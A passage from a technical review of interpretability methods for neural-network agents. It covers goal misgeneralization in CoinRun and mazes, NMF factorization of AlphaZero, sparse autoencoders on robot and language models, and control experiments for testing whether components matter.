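On ordinary levels, the coin's attribution is positive. Away from the wall, the attribution vanishes although the coin's channel is just as active, and erasing the coin from the end of a level leaves the value unchanged. The example reproduces the pattern of the experiments, though these involved two different networks and nobody has shown that either computes anything like *f*. It shows that the attributions on ordinary levels could not have ruled this pattern out. An attribution describes what the network computes on the inputs tested, so it does not identify the agent's goal, which also depends on what the agent would do when the coin and the wall are apart.

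Identifying an agent's goal requires tests in which the candidate goals lead to different actions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) includes such a test in its formal definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome when it would change its behaviour if the outcome were guaranteed. By this definition, the ordinary CoinRun agent did not intend to get the coin, because it would run to the end regardless. The agent trained with varied coin positions did intend to get it, because it stops heading for the end when the coin is right in front of it.

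The result of one such test may not hold for other agents, even those trained the same way. In a maze experiment, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow gem, then offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It consistently went for the star, as if colour mattered more than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that agents with the same training can generalize differently depending only on the random seed. It traced an apparent preference for shape to which colour channel (red, green or blue) an agent happened to use to detect its target.

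Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested choices of this kind on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. To see whether the choices were consistent, they gave every object a score *s* and assumed that

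$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, even among objects that had never been a target. Shape usually affected preferences more than colour did, and a preference from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. Brown and Young also predicted preferences from an agent's training history, using a model with a few parameters and no access to the network's activations.

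Their approach predicts what an agent will pursue without locating the cause inside the network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* instead examines the network's internals, in this case the last convolutional layer of an agent that looks for cheese. In two of eight example mazes, the activations of channel 121 added up to about 35 and 37, and in both the path to the cheese led upwards. In the other six, the totals were between 1 and 11. The channel may therefore be part of the agent's sense of direction, but as with the coin component, a response to the cheese's location does not show that the agent is trying to reach it.

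## Other networks: the same factorization and newer decompositions

The CoinRun agent is small, and its designers simplified it to make it easier to interpret. Other researchers have applied NMF to larger networks, or used different decompositions on game-playing agents, robot controllers and language models. Few of them have both measured how much each component contributes to an output and removed some components to see what changed, as Hilton and colleagues did.

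### Factorizing a chess network

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it plays at a superhuman level when its network guides a tree search. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) factorized the activations of each of the network's 20 blocks of layers. Each block outputs an 8 × 8 × 256 array, with 256 channels for each square of the board. As in the CoinRun study, the researchers stacked the activations from 10,000 positions into a matrix with 640,000 rows and 256 columns. They fitted 36 components per block, 720 in all.

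Several of the components they could explain track possible moves. In the first block, one component marks diagonal moves of up to three squares towards the upper right. A 3 × 3 filter reaches one square in each direction, so connecting opposite corners of the board takes seven filters in succession, and the network can only compute long moves over several blocks. A component in the third block counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. Another seems to mark good moves, such as capturing an undefended queen.

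Most components in the later blocks remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of components, or that some components are too complex to understand without reference to earlier layers. The maps may also be misleading, because although every block has the shape of a chessboard, the activations at a square such as e4 need not describe that square.

The researchers neither attributed AlphaZero's outputs to the components nor removed any of them. They did study what the value estimate depends on, but used human concepts for this. They fitted the formula

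$$\hat v = \tanh(w^{\top}c + b)$$

to 100,000 positions, where *c* contains scores for six concepts from the chess program Stockfish. Material (the value of the pieces) began to predict AlphaZero's estimate after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility after 32,000. This shows which concepts go along with a high estimate, but not which components produce it. McGrath and colleagues say that their work with concepts measures correlation and not causation, and that interpretations of the NMF components need quantitative validation, ideally by changing the input.

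Another of their analyses shows why. They measured which pieces tend to be on the board when a given activation is high. One early activation responds to a pattern on d3, e3 and f3, but it also correlates with rooks on a1 and a8. Its filter covers only the nine squares centered on e4, so the rooks can't affect the activation. They correlate because the pattern occurs mostly in openings, when the rooks have not yet moved.

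Removing a component from AlphaZero would take a different edit from the one used on CoinRun. Its blocks have the residual connections that Hilton and colleagues left out of their agent, so a block with input *z* outputs

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z + g(z)\big)$$

where *g* stands for the block's convolutions. Editing the weights of *g* to project out a component would give ReLU(*z* + *g*(*Pz*)), which still passes the component on through the first term. The edit has to replace *z* in both places. This matters in practice, because McGrath and colleagues followed one detector, for opposing pawns in the centre, through all 20 blocks. It also suggests that the 720 components include the same features several times over.

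### A low test loss without clear features

Networks trained on CoinRun can also be accurate and hard to interpret, so the complexity of chess may not be the only reason some of AlphaZero's components remain unexplained. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict CoinRun's reward from two consecutive frames. He studied them using generated images, edited frames, and probes (simple models trained to estimate a quantity from a network's activations), rather than by factorizing their activations.

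Only 0.93% of the transitions in his data earn the reward of 10, so always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of

$$10^2 \times 0.0093 \times 0.9907 \approx 0.92$$

One network's error on held-out data fell to 0.046 after 15 passes through the training set, and another's fell to 0.038 after 40, a reduction of about 95% in both cases.

Filan then generated images to maximize the predicted reward. As with Hilton and colleagues' attempts, the results did not look like objects. They were mostly noise, with pink areas in the first frame that turned cyan in the second. The first network predicted rewards of 200 to 1,200 for them. Random pixels also received high predictions. The table shows the average predictions for these and for edited versions of 16 real transitions in which the agent takes the coin.

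| Input | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the coin, original frames | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Agent and coin moved to the left | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Coin placed above the agent, which jumps up to it | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| The same random pixels in both frames | 9.9 | 70.5 |

The correct answer in the first three rows is 10. The networks evidently detect the usual way of taking a coin, from the side and on the ground, rather than any contact with a coin.

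Filan's networks still seemed to predict reward correctly after other edits, including removing the coin, replacing it with an enemy, and extending the platform so that no wall followed the coin. The last result differs from that of Koch and colleagues, whose critic responded to the end wall and not to the coin. The difference makes sense because a critic estimates future reward, while Filan's networks predict only immediate reward. An agent spends several steps near the wall before it takes the coin, and those steps earn no reward.

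The probes tested whether the networks represent the distance between the agent and the coin. In frames where the two were close, guessing the average distance gave an error of 1.83. The best probe of the first network used the third of its five convolutional layers and had an error of 0.86. The same probe on an untrained network had an error of 1.85, so training had produced some information about distance. But this information was imprecise, and in the last layer the probe did no better than guessing (1.82).

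A probe can do poorly even when the network represents the feature. Filan's probes received activations averaged over the whole screen, so they could miss a network that records the positions of the agent and the coin separately. He also considered that a network might use an unusual function of distance. To simplify the problem, he trained networks to estimate the average distance between dots of the same colour in an image. Even there, the best probes only halved the error of guessing.

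Filan concludes that his tools did not reveal how the reward networks work, and suspects that the networks do not represent understandable features as directions in their activations. NMF also assumes that features are directions, so factorizing these networks would be a useful test. Clear components for the coin and the agent would suggest that his tools had missed something. The networks' low test loss does not show whether their features are understandable, because any features that work on ordinary frames can produce it.

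### Building a new policy from the parts

If components capture what a policy uses, it should be possible to build a similar policy from them. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*, factorize the activations of a convolutional policy with NMF and train a simpler policy to imitate the original from the resulting components. In each state, the new policy selects one linear model from a small set, and that model predicts the action. If *s* contains the strengths of the components and *m* is the selected model, such a policy scores the actions by computing

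$$z = B_m s + c_m$$

Most entries of *B<sub>m</sub>* are zero, so a person can see which components favour which action. Bekkemoen and Langseth tested the method in Car Racing, Pong, Breakout and Ms Pacman. They report that the linear models use the same features as the original policies and capture the policies' behaviour in critical states.

Successful imitation shows that the components contain enough information to choose the actions, but it is weaker evidence about how the original policy chooses them. If two components always have the same strength, the linear model may use one while the original policy uses the other, the same ambiguity as with CoinRun's coin and wall. One could test this by setting each component to zero in the original network and checking whether the action probabilities change as the linear model predicts.

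*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) simplifies the input much further for agents that play Go on a 7 × 7 board. A network turns each board position into a vector of 128 numbers, and K-means assigns that vector to the nearest of 64 cluster centres. Pravetz then trains a new policy that receives only the cluster's index.

K-means can be written as the same product *WH* that NMF uses, with the restriction that every row of *W* contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Because this restriction prevents K-means from combining components, it needs a separate cluster for a scene with a coin and a buzzsaw, which NMF can describe as the sum of two components. For ten objects that may each be present or absent, K-means needs up to 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 clusters.

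Pravetz replaced the cluster number with a different one in 2,500 trials, and the chosen move changed in 69.4% of them. He concludes that the clusters cause the agent's decisions. The experiment shows this only for the new policy, where some effect was almost guaranteed because the cluster number is that policy's only input. It does not test whether the original network, which had all 128 numbers, treats the boards in a cluster alike.

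He also measured each cluster's importance by making the agent play random legal moves whenever that cluster came up. Doing this for one cluster, which covers 15.4% of positions, lowered the share of games won from 100% to 51.8%. Doing it for the most common cluster, which covers 33.0%, lowered the share only to 90.6%. How often a cluster occurs is therefore a poor guide to its importance, much as a component's activity in CoinRun is a poor guide to its attribution.

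However, winning these games doesn't require much understanding of Go, so a high win rate doesn't show that the clusters capture strategy. In one variant, a faulty matching step gave every board the same label. The policy therefore always produced the same output, but it still won 97.2% of its games against the same opponent, the Go program GnuGo.

Pravetz also transferred policies between agents by pairing up their clusters, without further training. The two best of six transfers won 69.5% and 76.4% of their games, but a comparison with random pairings weakens this result. In a smaller test of one of these transfers, the chosen pairing won 68.8% of games, while random pairings averaged 48.4%. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.29), and individual random pairings ranged from 0% to 96%.

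The method failed in Breakout, where the policy based on clusters earned 0.3 points per life, the same as random play, compared with 15.1 for the original agent. Pravetz explains that the right move depends on the ball's velocity, so frames in the same cluster can require opposite moves. Bekkemoen and Langseth report that their NMF components worked in Breakout. This suggests that the problem was giving each frame a single label, not the game itself, although the two studies used different agents and training methods.

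### Changing activations in the original network

A more direct test changes the original network while it is running. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) did this to an agent that looks for cheese in a maze, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They examined individual channels instead of computing a decomposition, and identified eleven that track the cheese's location. They could partly control where the agent went by changing these channels' activations. They also found that the network represents its goal redundantly, as the CoinRun agent does with buzzsaws.

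Redirecting an agent is in one respect better evidence than making it fail, because many kinds of damage can make an agent fail but are unlikely to send it to a square the researcher chose in advance.

Recent work on larger networks mostly uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations from a few active features. Given activations *h*, it computes feature strengths *z* and a reconstruction *ĥ*:

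$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature, like a row of *H* in NMF. Unlike NMF components, these directions can have negative entries, and they often outnumber the activations. The method therefore relies on sparsity, rather than non-negativity as in NMF, to make features understandable.

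*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to two robot-control networks, OpenVLA and π<sub>0.5</sub>. Both networks take camera images and a written instruction as input. The autoencoders kept an average of 64 features active at a time, out of 32,768 for OpenVLA and 1,024 or 2,048 for π<sub>0.5</sub>.

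The researchers first checked whether the robots could still complete simulated tasks when the reconstruction replaced the activations. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, the autoencoder explained 99.9% of the variance, but the robot failed every task. In layer 31 it explained 99.5%, and the success rate fell from 68.0% to 34.8%. But in π<sub>0.5</sub>, success stayed above 95% in every layer they tested. The small part that a reconstruction misses can evidently be essential. The same could be true of NMF, since it also minimizes squared error. One could check this in CoinRun by passing *WH* to the next layer in place of the activations of layer 2b and counting how many levels the agent completes.

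Because of this problem, Jin and colleagues did not use the reconstruction when they silenced a feature. They subtracted only that feature's contribution from the original activations:

$$h' = h - z_i d_i$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the feature's direction. This is a more limited change than the blindness edit, which removes everything along a direction, including what other features contribute to it. If the encoder gives a feature a strength of zero, silencing it changes nothing.

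They chose some features because their activity changed at key moments in the robot's movement, such as a grasp or a release, and others because they were the most active on average over the task. They also picked others at random from the features that were active in at least one run and that no other method had selected. The table gives success rates after silencing one feature at a time, averaged over the selected features.

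| Network and layer | Unedited | Features tied to key moments | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub>, vision and language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub>, action part, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

For OpenVLA, the random features are a weak comparison because they may rarely be active, in which case silencing them would change almost nothing. The most active features are a fairer comparison. Silencing them lowered performance by 4.5 percentage points, while silencing the features tied to key moments lowered it by 19.2, so activity alone does not explain the larger effect.

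In the action part of π<sub>0.5</sub>, silencing almost any prominent feature disabled the robot. This shows that the layer is sensitive, but not what each feature does. Jin and colleagues also compared the tasks a feature was meant to affect with other tasks. In both OpenVLA and the action part of π<sub>0.5</sub>, success fell by nearly the same amount on the two sets of tasks. They suggest that the features belong to computations that many tasks share. For example, almost every task would need a feature for closing the gripper, so that feature could be easy to understand and still fail a test of whether it affects only certain tasks. The CoinRun test avoided this problem by counting deaths separately for each hazard.

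Strengthening features had subtler effects. When Jin and colleagues multiplied one feature by 1.5, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and strengthening another raised the lift by 7.2 cm. The robot completed the task in all 50 trials, so the success rate alone would have missed both changes. One of the two features came from the random sample, so the ranking methods do not identify every feature that affects behaviour.

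### Factorization against autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have worked better on some networks than on others. In *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained them on agents that play Ms. Pacman and found fewer interpretable features and more dead features (ones that are never active) than earlier applications had led him to expect. Dead features were also common in OpenVLA, where only 3.1% of the features in layer 16 were ever active.

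The best direct comparison with factorization comes from language models. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, studied GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Activations in such models can be negative, which rules out ordinary NMF. The researchers therefore used a variant that constrains only one of the two matrices:

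$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Here each column of *A* contains the activations for one piece of text, the columns of *Z* are the features, and *Y* gives their strengths. Features can have negative entries, but the model can still only add them. The researchers also kept only the largest entries of each feature, so that each feature involves a small group of neurons.

The same idea would suit the value attributions in CoinRun, which can be positive or negative. Applying it would mean constraining the components but not their strengths. Hilton and colleagues obtained much the same structure by stacking the positive and negative attributions.

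To test whether the features matched concepts, Shafran and colleagues had a language model describe what the strongest examples of each feature had in common. The language model then wrote five sentences that express the concept and five neutral ones. The score compares the feature's average similarity to the activations for each set:

$$S = \log\frac{\bar a_{\text{concept}}}{\bar a_{\text{neutral}}}$$

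More than three quarters of the features had a positive score, meaning they matched the concept sentences better. The scores were similar to those of published autoencoders and better than those of autoencoders with the same number of features trained on the same data. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the small autoencoders.

They also tested the features causally by strengthening one while the model continued the words "I think that". Another language model judged whether the text moved towards the concept and remained fluent. They generated 112 continuations per feature, eight at each of seven strengths in both directions. They report that their features did better than those of autoencoders and better than a supervised method that subtracts the average activations for texts without a concept from those for texts with it.

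This is encouraging for factorization, but strengthening a feature doesn't test whether a behaviour depends on it. The removals in CoinRun did test this. Shafran and colleagues also found that features for related concepts, such as the days of the week, share a core group of neurons. Deleting that group to remove one day would probably damage the others.

### Controls for game agents

Understandable features can appear even in untrained networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well as features from trained models on common measures, including automated ratings of interpretability. A good score on these measures is therefore not enough to show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

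The problem is probably worse in CoinRun. A coin always consists of the same few coloured pixels, so even a random filter responds to every coin in much the same way. If that response happens to be strong, the filter's dataset examples will all contain coins, and a person will label it a coin detector. Researchers could measure how often this happens by factorizing an untrained network with the same architecture on the same frames, mixing its components with the trained agent's, and having people label them without knowing which is which. Filan similarly compared probes on trained and untrained networks, and the trained network did better.

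Interventions need a different control. Jin and colleagues compared their edits with equally large changes in directions that did not come from the autoencoder. In CoinRun, removing a component *v* changes the activations *a* at a position by a vector of length *v*·*a*/‖*v*‖. A matching control would subtract a vector of that length in some other direction *u*, where *u* has length 1:

$$a' = a - \frac{v\cdot a}{\lVert v\rVert}\,u$$

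For example, if the buzzsaw channel has an activation of 3 at some position, the control would leave that channel unchanged and lower a different channel by 3 at that position. The disturbance is as large as in the real edit and occurs in the same places, mostly around buzzsaws. If the agent died on buzzsaws about as often as after the real edit, the deaths would be due to the disturbance and not to missing information about buzzsaws. Deleting a random channel everywhere would not test this, because that channel might be inactive near buzzsaws.

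The decomposition can also vary from run to run. When Pravetz repeated his clustering with three random seeds, the results had an adjusted Rand index of only 0.214, where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For NMF, researchers could match components from several runs by the similarity of their weights and repeat the blindness edit with each version. If the increase in deaths on buzzsaws varied widely between versions, the result would depend on the particular factorization as well as on the network.
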